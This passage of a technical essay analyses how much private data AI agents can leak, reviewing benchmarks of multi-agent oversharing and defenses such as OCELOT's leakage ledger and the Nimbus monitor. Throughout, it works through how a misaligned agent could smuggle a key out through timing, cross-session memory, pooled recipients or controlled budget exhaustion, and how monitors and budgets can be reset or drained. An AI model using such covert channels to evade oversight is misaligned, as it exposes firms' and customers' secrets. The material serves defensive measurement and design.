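C = −log₂ min_λ Σᵧ p₁(y)^λ p₀(y)^(1−λ)

The minimum is over λ from 0 to 1. After n observations, the remaining gap is roughly proportional to 2^(−nC). For the meeting replies, C is 0.74, so in the long run each further reply shrinks the gap by about 40 percent. The rate is the same for mutual information and maximal leakage. If there are more than two secrets, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines the rate.

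Noise therefore delays a repeated leak without stopping it. A timing signal that is right only 51 percent of the time has a C of about 0.0003, so it takes roughly 3,500 further observations to halve the gap. That delay may be enough to protect a secret that expires in a week, but not one that stays the same for years. A firm can also stop the noise from averaging out by making the agent give the same answer to repeated requests.

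For a secret with few possible values, an evaluator can cap the leak at the sum of the limits or the logarithm of the number of values, whichever is smaller. The logarithm helps little with a 128-bit key, because the leak can keep growing until the agent has sent the whole key. An agent that deliberately sends new digits in every task leaks at the maximum rate until then.

### Tests of several channels in one agent system

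In tests of real language models, the amount of private data found to leak depends heavily on which channel the evaluator checks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 office tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, and the agent needed only three of them. Each model did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a helper. A run counted as a leak if the channel being checked contained at least one field that the task didn't require.

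| Where the evaluators looked | Share of 4,979 runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of a pair | 27.2% |
| Messages within a pair | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of a pair | 46.7% |
| Any of a pair's three channels | 68.9% |

The agent pairs leaked less private data in their final outputs than the single agents did, perhaps only because their instructions were more structured, but they passed much more of it to each other. Leaks in the three channels overlapped almost completely. The channels' leak rates add up to 142.7 percent, but only 68.9 percent of runs leaked in any channel, and every run that leaked in memory also leaked in another channel.

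In 41.7 percent of all runs, private data appeared in the messages or the memory but not in the final output. A check of final outputs would have missed about 60 percent of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7 percent as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

The rate for messages was 69.3 percent without an attack and 66.3 percent under the strongest attacks, so the agents were apparently sharing too much routinely. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the high rate was partly due to attacks.

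A smaller test with 100 tasks per model covered data sent to outside tools and the system's logs. Unneeded private data reached the tools in 62 to 86 percent of tasks, depending on the model, and reached the logs even more often. Defenses that worked well on one channel did nothing for others. In a set of tasks designed to test defenses, a filter on final outputs cut the leak rate there from 48 to 1 percent, while the rate in messages and memory stayed at 31 percent. An experimental filter on the internal channels lowered their rate from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, but task completion also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent.

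These are rates of oversharing, not exfiltration. A message between two of a firm's own agents reaches an outsider only if someone breaks into one of the agents or reads the logs, and El Yagoubi and colleagues don't claim that every case of oversharing is a breach. Data sent to an outside tool is closer to exfiltration. The rates don't measure how much data each run gave away, and the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

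Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, looked only at what an attacker could see from outside. They sent 30 malicious queries to each of four small agent systems, repeated this five times, and tested models from several providers, including MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI. For each query, they recorded whether the attacker recovered any of the private items the agent had looked up, and whether the attacker recovered all of them.

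| System and visible channel | Queries that leaked something | Queries that leaked everything looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with a memory of past records | 100% | 100% |
| Agent that answers from private documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Agent with a tool, through what it sends to the tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Agent with a tool, through the tool's repeated reply | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The last two rows cover the same task, each with a different channel open. With GPT-4o, the attacker recovered everything in 49 percent of queries through the data sent to the tool, and in every query through the tool's reply. A result for one channel is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model and task. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private data from the queries to the tool agent, at most 7 percent of queries still leaked anything. Unlike the oversharing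 within pairs of agents, these leaks were mostly caused by the attacker.

Repeated queries retrieved some of the same records here too. One of the memory agents held 200 records and looked up four per query. Its 30 queries made 120 lookups but retrieved only 55 different records. Adding up the leak from each query would have given more than twice the true total.

Neither study would have detected the trick with the pad, because Huang and colleagues scored each channel by itself, and El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a combined leak only if at least one channel contained recognizable private data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, says that step-by-step controls are least able to address disclosures that emerge only when responses are combined.

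### Channels nobody listed

El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven places where data can end up: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. Their list omits timing, but Issa and colleagues cite research in which keystroke timing on an encrypted connection narrowed the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits.

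If a designer discovers an overlooked channel that can leak at most k bits, whatever happens on the others, the additive rule raises the total limit by at most k. But k may be larger than the original total. Suppose each of the office agent's four time slots lasts an hour, the agent can act at any moment within it, and web servers record arrivals to the millisecond. There are then 14.4 million possible times instead of four. The limit rises from 13 to 34.8 bits per task, and four tasks are enough to leak the key.

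Some channels exist only when observers combine their records. The web server logs when the agent fetched a page, and the sender of the invitation sees when the reply arrived. Together, these times show which came first. The agent can use this order to send one more bit, which neither observer could read alone.

### Memory that links sessions

The office agent can leak its key in ten tasks if it remembers which digits it has already sent. Erasing its memory after each task would slow the leak but not stop it. The agent could divide the key into 16 numbered pieces of eight digits, then send a randomly chosen piece and its number in each task. This needs 12 bits per task, which is within the limit. On average, the outsider would have all 16 pieces after about 54 tasks. The agent could avoid this delay by using the date to decide which digits to send, as long as the outsider knew the rule.

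Memory can also carry a secret from a safe session into an unsafe one. Suppose an agent handles the key in a session with no outside connection, and later answers strangers' emails in a session without access to the key. Tested separately, each session leaks 0 bits. But if the agent saves the key in its notes during the first session, it can send the key out in the second. By the additive rule, a limit on the second session's leakage has to hold for anything the first might have left in memory. An evaluator who starts every test with an empty memory can't establish such a limit.

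### Sinks that pool what they receive

The office agent's total of 13 bits applies when a single outsider sees everything. If each of the 1,024 pages is on a different server, and the servers' owners don't share their records, each owner learns much less. An owner sees either a visit in one of four time slots or no visit, and these five possibilities amount to 2.3 bits. The sender of the invitation sees the reply and the slot, which together amount to 3 bits.

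All 1,025 sinks together can leak at most 13 bits per task, a limit found by counting the combinations that can occur. Adding up the sinks' separate limits would give almost 2,400 bits, which is too high because the agent fetches only one page.

A firm can rely on the lower limits for single sinks only if the sinks don't cooperate, but one company may host many of the pages, and an attacker may control several of them.

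Pooling is also a danger when different agents hold different parts of a secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes tests in which no single agent had enough data to reveal a sensitive fact, but someone who questioned several agents could work it out from their individually harmless answers. The paper also tested two defenses. Having each agent reason about what the questioner might be trying to learn reduced the leaks but made the agents noticeably less useful for ordinary requests. Having the agents consult each other before answering gave a better balance between protection and usefulness, although the agents may pass private data to each other while consulting.

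## Can a running agent be held to a leakage budget?

The limits on how much each of an agent's releases can leak add up, so a program can keep a running total of what the agent may have leaked and stop it when the total reaches a set number of bits. That number is a leakage budget, and it can cover a task, a session or a longer period. Counting too few bits for a release lets the agent leak more than the budget allows, while counting too many forces it to stop before its work is done.

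### Charging for each release

The counting bound never underestimates how much a task can leak, provided the list of observations is complete. Suppose the firm sets a budget of 39 bits for its office agent's 128-bit key. By this bound, each task can leak up to 13 bits, so the agent can do three tasks before the firm has to replace the key. An outsider who observed all three would have at most a one in 2⁸⁹ chance of guessing the key.

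This method doesn't work for free text. A 200-token note counts as more than 3,000 bits, even if it is an honest reply that has nothing to do with the key. A budget small enough to protect the key would be too small to allow even one such note.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that bounds leakage by counting bytes. For each kind of confidential data, such as payroll records, a program counts how many bytes the agent has read and how many it has sent out since. The leak can't exceed the smaller total. An agent that has read 64 confidential bytes and then sent two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes.

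Counting bytes does little to protect small secrets. The office agent's key is only 16 bytes, so a single short message could contain all of it. To protect such secrets, Eisenach and colleagues propose splitting the agent into a private part that can read the secrets but has no network access, and a networked part that cannot read them. The networked part offers a menu of N options and the private part only picks one, which leaks at most log₂ N bits however much the private part has read. They have not yet implemented this design.

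The alternative is to estimate how much each message reveals and subtract only that amount from the budget. An agent can then write ordinary text without using up its budget immediately, but the budget limits the true leak only if the estimates are high enough.

### How OCELOT works

*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) charges estimated leakage against a budget for agents that handle personal data, such as names, dates of birth and payment details. It runs on the user's machine and intercepts whatever the agent is about to send, including to the company that hosts its language model.

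Recognizing that a sentence hints at a medical diagnosis takes a language model, but planted text could fool that model. OCELOT therefore uses a model only to describe a release and leaves the decision to a fixed program:

1. A small language model, called the defender, marks each piece of the message that involves a secret. It labels the type of data and whether the recipient needs it. It then proposes to release the piece, replace it with something coarser (such as a birth year), substitute a standard phrase, black it out or delete it.
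2. The fixed program, called the verifier, checks the labels against a signed rulebook for that type of task. It looks for sensitive data that the defender missed, and treats anything without a valid label as highly sensitive. It also asks the defender random questions about the message in a separate pass, and rejects the release if the answers contradict the labels.
3. The verifier looks up a charge for each piece in a table. If a piece might belong to several types of data, the highest charge applies. The verifier multiplies the sum by 1 for a service that the task requires, by 2 for a partly trusted recipient and by 4 for a hostile one.
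4. A separate calculation estimates how much the release would help an attacker. If the estimate exceeds the charge by more than a set margin, the verifier rejects the release.
5. The verifier adds the charge to the total in a tamper-evident ledger. If the new total is within the budget, the message goes out. Otherwise the verifier tries less revealing versions, and if none is acceptable it refuses or asks the user.

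Xie and Li give the example of an agent that books a flight with a leakage budget of 4 bits. The search sends no personal data to the travel site and uses none of the budget. To buy the ticket, the agent has to give the airline the passenger's name and date of birth, which count as 1.2 and 1.4 bits in the example. That leaves 1.4 bits.

To set the real charges, Xie and Li had two language models play the attacker on at least 500 sample messages for each combination of data type and treatment. Each model saw the treated message and assigned a probability to every candidate value of the secret. The leak from one message is

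log₂ (highest probability after the message ÷ highest probability before it)

This is min-entropy leakage calculated for a single observation rather than averaged over all of them. Xie and Li aimed for budget deductions at least as large as the leak in 95 percent of cases.

### What the proof covers

Xie and Li prove that the total charges in the ledger never exceed the budget. The total starts at zero, and the verifier approves a release only if the new total is within the budget. Fooling the defender doesn't change this, because the defender doesn't set charges or approve releases.

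The theorem would hold even if every charge in the table were zero, so it doesn't show that the charges cover the true leak. Xie and Li state that they have no theorem about this. They argue that no defense could prove a limit on the true leak against an attacker with unlimited computing power and arbitrary background knowledge. That is too pessimistic for an agent with few possible outputs, since the counting bound limits the average leak to any attacker, but it is more reasonable for an agent that writes free text.

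The charge was at least as large as the leak in 96.6 percent of releases when the leak was measured with the models that had set the charges. With two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that share fell to 92.1 percent, so about one release in 13 leaked more than its charge. The excess was small, averaging 0.06 bits. Allowing for the verifier's safety margin raised the share from 92.1 to 95.3 percent.

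The overall figure also includes data that OCELOT had deleted or blacked out, which can hardly leak. Against the stronger models, the charges covered 90.4 percent of pieces released in full and 89.7 percent of those replaced with something coarser. A long task is therefore likely to include an undercharged release. If each release independently has a 7.9 percent chance of being undercharged, 56 percent of tasks with ten releases will include at least one that is.

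Xie and Li also report that none of OCELOT's 22,585 approved runs exceeded 4 bits. They present this as confirmation of the theorem, but it seems to be a separate experimental result. When they switched off the rule that treats unlabeled data as highly sensitive, 14.3 percent of runs exceeded the limit, even though the ledger would still have kept the charges within the budget. These counts must therefore be based on measured leakage, which the theorem doesn't bound.

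### OCELOT's test results

The main benchmark has 500 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and retrieving medical records. The table compares OCELOT with CaMeL, which hides untrusted text from the planning model, and with a monitor that estimates leaks but doesn't block them. Xie and Li also tested that monitor with a budget added.

| Defense | Average leakage | Tasks completed | Runs over 4 bits |
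|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% | 0% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules instead of the defender | 1.07 bits | 81.9% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% | 0% |
| Monitor with a budget | 1.42 bits | 78.4% | 7.2% |
| Monitor without a budget | 2.84 bits | 89.8% | 52.6% |

Adding a budget to the monitor halved the leakage, but the agent completed fewer tasks because the monitor could only release a piece of data in full or block it. OCELOT can send a coarser version instead, which probably explains much of its advantage. CaMeL, like the monitor, releases data in full or not at all. It has no setting for partly trusted recipients, so Xie and Li treated them as untrusted, which may have lowered its completion rate.

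Xie and Li generated this benchmark's tasks from the same rulebooks that determine OCELOT's charges and supplied the defender's training examples, so the test favors OCELOT. They therefore tested OCELOT on 200 tasks written by people, with labels from three annotators who worked independently of the rulebooks. Its average leakage roughly doubled to 0.61 bits, task completion fell to 85.4 percent, and the charge was at least as large as the leak in 89.4 percent of releases. OCELOT still leaked less and completed more tasks than the other defenses.

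Another test measured how often attackers could name the secret after pooling what several sinks had received. Against OCELOT, the success rate rose from 1.2 percent with one sink to 11.9 percent with eight. With four sinks it was 6.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for CaMeL and at least 33.6 percent for the other defenses. OCELOT counts leakage to all sinks against one budget, which limits their combined leakage, but each sink receives only part of the total, so attackers can gain a lot by pooling.

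### Is a date of birth worth 1.4 bits?

A date of birth that could be any of the roughly 36,500 days in a century contains log₂ 36,500 ≈ 15.2 bits, and an agent that reveals the full date leaks all of them. Yet the flight example counts 1.4 bits, and the limit in the comparison with other defenses is 4 bits. If all candidate dates are equally likely, 1.4 bits is right only when there are two or three of them.

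Xie and Li call the 1.4 bits a placeholder and say that the final charges come from the calibration. Their appendices describe the calibration in detail but don't list the calibrated charge for a date of birth or the number of candidate dates. By default, every candidate on a list in the rulebook is equally likely. The only size they give is for the separate calculation in step 4, which allows at most 16 values per variable. Sixteen equally likely values are 4 bits, the same as the comparison limit. On that scale, a date of birth might be one of 16 age bands.

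The gap therefore has two likely causes. The 1.4 bits were not a calibrated estimate, and the system calculates bits from a list of candidates that may be far shorter than the real range. Releasing a full date counts as 4 bits or less only if the list has at most 16 equally likely entries.

The leakage results also exclude everything the agent sends to services the task requires. When the agent gives the airline a full name and date of birth, the ledger records a charge, but the 0.31 bits don't include this disclosure. The airline could still misuse the data or lose it to a thief.

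The 0.31 bits are thus an average, over many tasks, of how much more confident two particular language models became about a secret after seeing what the other recipients saw. The models chose from a list of candidates each time. An increase of 0.31 bits multiplies the highest probability by 1.24, for example from 6.25 to 7.75 percent with 16 candidates. The average could also be 0.31 bits if one task in 13 leaked 4 bits and the rest leaked nothing. The average is useful for comparing defenses on the same tasks, with the same test models and lists. It doesn't mean that 14.9 of a date of birth's 15.2 bits remain secret, and it isn't comparable with the office agent's 13 bits, which is a limit for any attacker.

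The test with colluding sinks suggests that the scale also varies within the paper. Blind guessing among 16 equally likely candidates would succeed 6.25 percent of the time, but attackers with one sink succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time. That test must have had more candidates, unless the attackers did worse than chance. If blind guessing would have succeeded at most 1.2 percent of the time, eight sinks raised the chance of success at least tenfold, a leak of 3.3 bits or more.

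Counting the bits in each disclosure realistically would make a small budget hard to use. A 4-bit budget doesn't cover one full date of birth. If the firm raised it to 16 bits so that the agent could buy plane tickets, the agent could use the same 16 bits to give the date to someone else. A firm could instead approve necessary disclosures separately, by having an ordinary program send a specific piece of data to a specific recipient, and keep a small budget for everything else the agent sends.

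### A ledger with a proven limit

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a ledger for free text whose budget provably limits the leak. The ledger covers a narrower situation, in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document and gets help from a larger cloud model that sees the user's question but not the document. The cloud model suggests probabilities for each next token. The device adjusts them using the document, picks a token and sends back only the answer so far.

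The ledger subtracts from the budget for each adjustment. If p is the distribution the device would use without the document and q is the one it actually uses, the amount subtracted is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, which also measures the average evidence in an attacker's sequential test. If the document doesn't change the distribution, the token uses none of the budget. When the budget runs out, the device stops adjusting and samples from p. Yuan and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud receives is at most the budget, even if the cloud is malicious, but the proof doesn't cover timing.

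Because the budget limits mutual information, it allows rare but complete leaks, as in Smith's Program A. Yuan and colleagues calculate that with a budget of 5.8 bits, an attacker could still have up to a 34 percent chance of learning a random six-digit code. Keeping that chance to one in 1,000 would require a budget of about 0.009 bits, so the answer could barely depend on the document.

In one test, they hid such a code in 48 documents and asked for it. Without a budget, the code appeared in 46 of the 48 answers. With a budget of 5.8 or 23 bits, it never appeared. The code contains 19.9 bits, so the 23-bit budget doesn't guarantee that result.

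The budget greatly reduced accuracy on math problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud. The smaller of the two local models tested solved 41 percent of them alone and 83 percent with the cloud's help and no budget, with an average of 104 bits of leakage counted per answer. With a budget of 23 bits, it solved only 2 percent, because the budget ran out early in the solution and the rest of the answer followed a cloud model that had never seen the numbers. In a method that leaked nothing, the cloud wrote a program with placeholders and the device ran it offline on the real numbers. This solved 69 percent. On one set of questions about private documents, where answers were short, a 23-bit budget preserved most of the benefit of the cloud's help.

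### Nimbus: an estimated budget for conversations

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a monitor called Nimbus that tracks leakage over a whole conversation. It is meant to catch an attacker who extracts a password or access key a few characters at a time so that no single reply looks suspicious.

Nimbus uses a neural network to score how much better each reply fits the agent's real secrets than it fits 16 decoys. It adds up the scores, removes suspicious words when the total reaches 90 percent of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100 percent.

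The score for one reply can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, because the network picks the real secrets out of only 17 options. Even a reply containing a complete 128-bit key would add at most 4.09 bits to the total. With the 10-bit budget used in the tests, Nimbus can't block anything before the third reply. Chauhan and Revankar rely on other detectors to catch large leaks in a single reply.

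The test of Nimbus used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns were attempts to extract part of a secret. Nimbus caught 90 percent of the conversations, at turn 9 on average. A detector that judged each turn separately caught 12 percent, and one that looked for planted fake passwords caught 6 percent. With only 50 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for Nimbus's detection rate runs from about 78 to 97 percent. The attacks it missed came early in the conversation and ended before the total reached the budget.

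Nimbus blocked nothing by mistake, but the test doesn't show how often it would interrupt a long, harmless conversation. All 50 conversations contained attacks, and the separate set of harmless examples consisted of single prompts. A single prompt can't use up a 10-bit budget because one turn scores at most 4.09.

Chauhan and Revankar's method estimates a lower bound on mutual information, so the true leak may be larger than the total, and they don't claim that the budget limits it. The conference's summary of *Caught in the Act(ivation)* makes a stronger claim, that Nimbus "enforces" a budget in bits as part of a "formally grounded" defense. The paper itself describes the total as a practical warning signal, which better describes what the tests support.

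### When the budget runs out

Small errors in the charges can eventually stop an honest agent. If a monitor gives harmless replies an average score of 0.1 bits, a 10-bit budget runs out after about 100 of them. Stricter charges make this worse. When Xie and Li raised OCELOT's multiplier for hostile recipients from 4 to 6, leakage to those recipients fell from 0.49 to 0.33 bits, but OCELOT refused or cut back 15.8 percent of releases to them, up from 11.3 percent.

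Stopping the agent can itself leak information. If every task uses 13 bits of the budget, an outsider learns nothing from seeing the agent stop after three tasks. But if the amount depends on what the agent writes, a misaligned agent could control when it stops by choosing messages that use more or less of the budget. With 16 possible stopping points, that choice could leak 4 bits, which the budget has to include.

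If a leakage budget resets, an attacker can use it again. OCELOT's budget covers one task, so an attacker who obtained 4 new bits of the same 128-bit key in each task would have the whole key after 32 tasks. Chauhan and Revankar warn that someone could reset Nimbus by opening a new session. Repeated runs also make accidental leaks more likely. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra leaked private data in 45.0 percent of tasks on the first run, and in 54.1 percent at least once over repeated runs.

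A safer rule is to keep one running total of leakage for each secret and not reset it while the secret stays the same. Yuan and colleagues recommend a separate ledger for each document, because the leakage counted for each answer about it adds up. When a secret's budget runs out, the firm can replace an access key but not a customer's date of birth.

*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests budgets that carry over from task to task. In this system, a cloud model plans work on private files but sees only abstract descriptions of them. Each detail it sees uses up a fixed number of points from the budget, such as 0.5 for the type of file and 3 for a link to another file. The points are rough weights that the researchers chose, so they don't measure bits. Over 58 tasks, the budgets ran out in all ten areas of work, and the system shut out eight files or other items completely. The average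 quality of the plans fell only from 0.773 to 0.767 on a scale of 0 to 1, but for coding tasks, which kept returning to the same files, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

Reusing earlier answers makes a budget last longer. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that alters a private value before first releasing it, stores the altered version, and returns that same version for every later request. Repeated requests then use none of the budget, because the recipients learn nothing new. This wouldn't help with an agent that has to send different information in each task.

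An attacker who can't steal a secret may still be able to use up the secret's leakage budget. With a budget of 39 bits, three emails that each trigger a task are enough to stop the office agent's work until the firm replaces the key. Xie and Li exclude such attacks from their threat model. *Big Bird* (2025) studies the same problem in web advertising, where a browser limits how much advertisers can learn about a user. Without further protection, one user action could let hostile sites drain the whole budget. Limiting how fast sites can use the budget would hurt small advertisers that have good reason to use a lot of it at once. A limit for each user action would still let a popular site drain the budget over many visits.

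The firm could give every sender a separate budget, so that a stranger could use up only their own. But the total leak would then grow with the number of senders. If each budget were 2 bits, an attacker with 64 email addresses could obtain the entire 128-bit key.

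## How many leaked bits are too many?

A budget of 39 bits protects the office agent's 128-bit key well, but it doesn't protect a merger plan at all, because whether a merger is coming is only one bit of information. To judge the risk from a given number of leaked bits, an evaluator also has to know the secret's size, its value, and how much work the attacker would still have to do after the leak.

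### What the attacker still has to guess

The table assumes that the office agent sends 13 new digits of its key in each task, the most it can, and that the attacker can test a million keys per second, for example by trying to decrypt a file with each one.

| Tasks observed | Bits leaked | Bits left | Keys left to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 63 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 290,000 years |
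| 6 | 78 | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 7 | 91 | 37 | 137 billion | 38 hours |
| 8 | 104 | 24 | 17 million | 17 seconds |
| 9 | 117 | 11 | 2,048 | 0.002 seconds |

The key goes from fairly safe to worthless within two tasks. When this happens depends on how many keys the attacker can test. After the sixth task, someone who can test a billion keys per second would need only 13 days to find the key. The change comes later if the attacker must guess on a login page that locks after ten failures. The chance of getting in would then be about one in 1.7 million after eight tasks and one in 205 after nine.

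Whether a firm plans to merge is a one-bit secret, so an attacker who learns that bit has nothing left to guess. The firm also can't replace the secret the way it could replace a key, though the secret loses its value once the firm announces the merger.

A model's weights contain far more bits than the office agent's key. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. An attacker sending out a million bits per second would need about 93 days to steal it, or about 46 days for a coarser copy with 4 bits per parameter. At the same speed, stealing the key would take about an eighth of a millisecond. At 13 bits per task, stealing the weights would take over 600 billion tasks.

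### The Orange Book's thresholds

Security engineers looked for an acceptable rate of leakage long before AI agents existed. In 1985 the US Defense Department issued a standard for evaluating computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy. Its title is *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, but engineers call it the Orange Book, after the color of its cover. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three thresholds for a covert channel's bandwidth, by which it means the number of bits per second the channel can carry:

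- **Over 100 bits per second** is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and the department thought it wrong to call a computer secure if data could leak as fast as a common device normally put it out.
- **Under 1 bit per second** is acceptable in most settings. Such slow channels are often deeply rooted in a system's design, and slowing them further could be very expensive.
- **Over 1 bit in 10 seconds** calls for an audit capability wherever possible, meaning that administrators can check whether anyone is using the channel. Closing every channel of 1 bit per second or more might make some systems too slow, but auditing them doesn't affect performance and allows administrators to detect and correct serious leaks.

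These reasons concern the speed of terminals and the cost of redesigning computers, and none depends on the size of the secret. The thresholds make sense for long documents, since a page of 3,000 characters would take almost seven hours to leak at 1 bit per second, but they make much less sense for a key, which is much shorter.

| Rate | One-bit merger plan | 128-bit key | Model with a trillion parameters |
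|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 21 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 1 second | 2 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 2,500 years |

If the office agent did one task an hour, it would meet the strictest of these thresholds but could still leak its whole key in ten hours. It could leak at most 0.0036 bits per second, about 1/28 of the audit threshold.

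### Short messages and zero capacity

Two researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory argued that a rate was the wrong thing to measure for short secrets. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, also objected to the word "bandwidth", which has a different meaning in communication theory. The proper term is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information in the long run. For a channel without noise, it is

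C = limit of (log₂ Mₜ) ÷ t as t grows

where Mₜ is the number of different messages that take time t to send. Because capacity is a limit over an infinite time, it doesn't reflect what happens in the first minute. That is fine for someone worried about very long files, but a short message may get through before the long run begins.

Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate is n ÷ (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet every bit arrives without error, and a 4-bit message takes only 15 ticks.

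Suppose a tick is one second and an agent uses this channel to send the firm's secrets:

| Secret | Bits to send | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a merger is planned | 1 | 1 second |
| A bid between 1 and 1,024 | 10 | 17 minutes |
| A four-digit PIN | 14 | 4.6 hours |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 10³¹ years |

The channel is harmless to the key, but an accomplice could use it to learn about the merger in one second and start buying shares. An evaluator who reported only the channel's capacity would miss this risk and give the channel a perfect score.

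Another of their examples is a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero. If those bits came from a 128-bit key, an attacker could quickly find the other 28 by trial and error. A firm could accidentally create a similar channel if its agent started sending data just before the monitor started running.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. Under it, a system's owner decides which leaks to tolerate based on a message's length in bits, how long it takes to leak and how accurately it arrives. The owner might accept a 10-bit message leaking over a week but not in one second. The owner can tighten the criterion for more sensitive secrets. Moskowitz and Kang set no numbers, so somebody has to choose them for each secret.

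One such criterion for the office agent's key is a limit of 39 leaked bits before the firm replaces the key. An attacker would still have to guess the other 89 bits, which would take about 20 million years at a trillion guesses per second. For the merger, limiting the length is pointless, so the firm has to limit how accurately someone can guess. It might decide that nobody who starts with even odds should be able to guess right more than 55 percent of the time before the announcement.

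Limiting accuracy is less useful for protecting a key. Suppose each of the key's 128 binary digits arrives correctly 99 percent of the time. The whole key arrives intact only 28 percent of the time, but 86 percent of the time at most two digits are wrong, and the attacker can then find the correct key by trying no more than 8,257 keys.

The counting bound limits the total leak after any number of tasks, including the first, so it doesn't have capacity's weakness. An evaluator can compare it directly with the length and time in a small message criterion.

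A stricter limit usually involves a tradeoff, as the Defense Department had recognized. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update by a user with low clearance goes through only if every user with higher clearance accepts it. A hijacked program with high clearance can send a 1 by rejecting an update and a 0 by accepting it. The designer can obscure this signal by making users reject some updates at random. With 15 users who each reject 10 percent of updates, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15 bits, but an honest update then needs almost five attempts on average. If they each reject 20 percent, the capacity is about 0.03 bits and an honest update needs an average of 28 attempts. The acceptable number of leaked bits therefore depends partly on how much useful work the owner will give up to reduce the leak.

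### Bits are not harm

Critics of bit counts can fairly object that the number of leaked bits doesn't measure the damage. A list of yes-or-no HIV test results for a million patients contains at most a million bits, and so does a small photograph of a meal.

Gain functions, which state what each guess is worth to the attacker for each possible secret, address part of this objection. Suppose a trader can bet on whether the firm will merge, winning $1 million if right and losing $1 million if wrong. If a merger is as likely as not, a bet is worth nothing on average. The trader then sees the office agent's reply to a meeting request, which indicates the correct outcome 90 percent of the time. A bet is now worth an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 million dollars, so the leak, measured as the increase in expected gain, is $0.8 million rather than a number of bits. A reply that revealed with the same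 accuracy whether the coffee machine was broken would carry the same 0.53 bits of mutual information but be worth nothing to the trader.

Someone still has to supply the dollar figures, and the attacker's gain may be a poor estimate of the victim's loss. A thief might sell a medical record for a few dollars, while the patient loses a job over it. An evaluator can put the patient's loss into the gain function instead. This assumes that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, so it gives a cautious estimate of the expected loss. But the firm that runs the agent will usually choose the figures, and it bears only part of the loss. The theory works equally well with the firm's figure or the patient's, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

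A gain function can't assign a value to a secret that isn't in its table. A firm that listed values for its passwords and customer records would probably leave out something like the remark about a possible lawsuit in the Singaporean and South Korean tests.

Maximal leakage partly avoids this problem, because the firm can treat everything the agent can read as one large secret. The cap then applies to any fact in the files, even one nobody thought of in advance, and the office agent can reveal at most 13 bits per task about all of them together. However, 13 bits can answer 13 yes-or-no questions, and a capable attacker will pick the most valuable ones. The firm therefore has to consider which 13 answers would hurt it or its customers most. This is easier than estimating the harm from leaking each sentence in every file, but it still takes judgment, and the people making that judgment may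 not know what is in the files.

### Limits on outbound data at AI developers

AI developers already limit what can leave their systems, mostly to protect model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included limits of this kind. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can flow out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic calls these controls more experimental than its other security measures, many of which follow common practice.

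Limits on outgoing traffic take advantage of the weights' large size. Stealing them either takes a long time or causes an unusual burst of traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. It may later have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. ASL-3 is meant to stop human attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but a limit on outgoing traffic would slow a misaligned agent just as much.

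Neither the report's account of these controls nor the accompanying post, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, gives a rate in bits. Anthropic updated its safety roadmap in April 2026, and the summary in its policy log mentions new research projects but no limit on outbound data. Keeping the figure private may be sensible, since a thief who knew which rate would trigger an alarm could stay just below it, but without the figure outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

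A limit that slows the theft of a model's weights can still let smaller secrets out. To make stealing a trillion-parameter model take at least a year, a developer would have to keep the leak below about 250,000 bits per second, but a channel of that speed could carry almost 2,000 different 128-bit keys every second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues noted the same weakness in checks that recompute a model's output.

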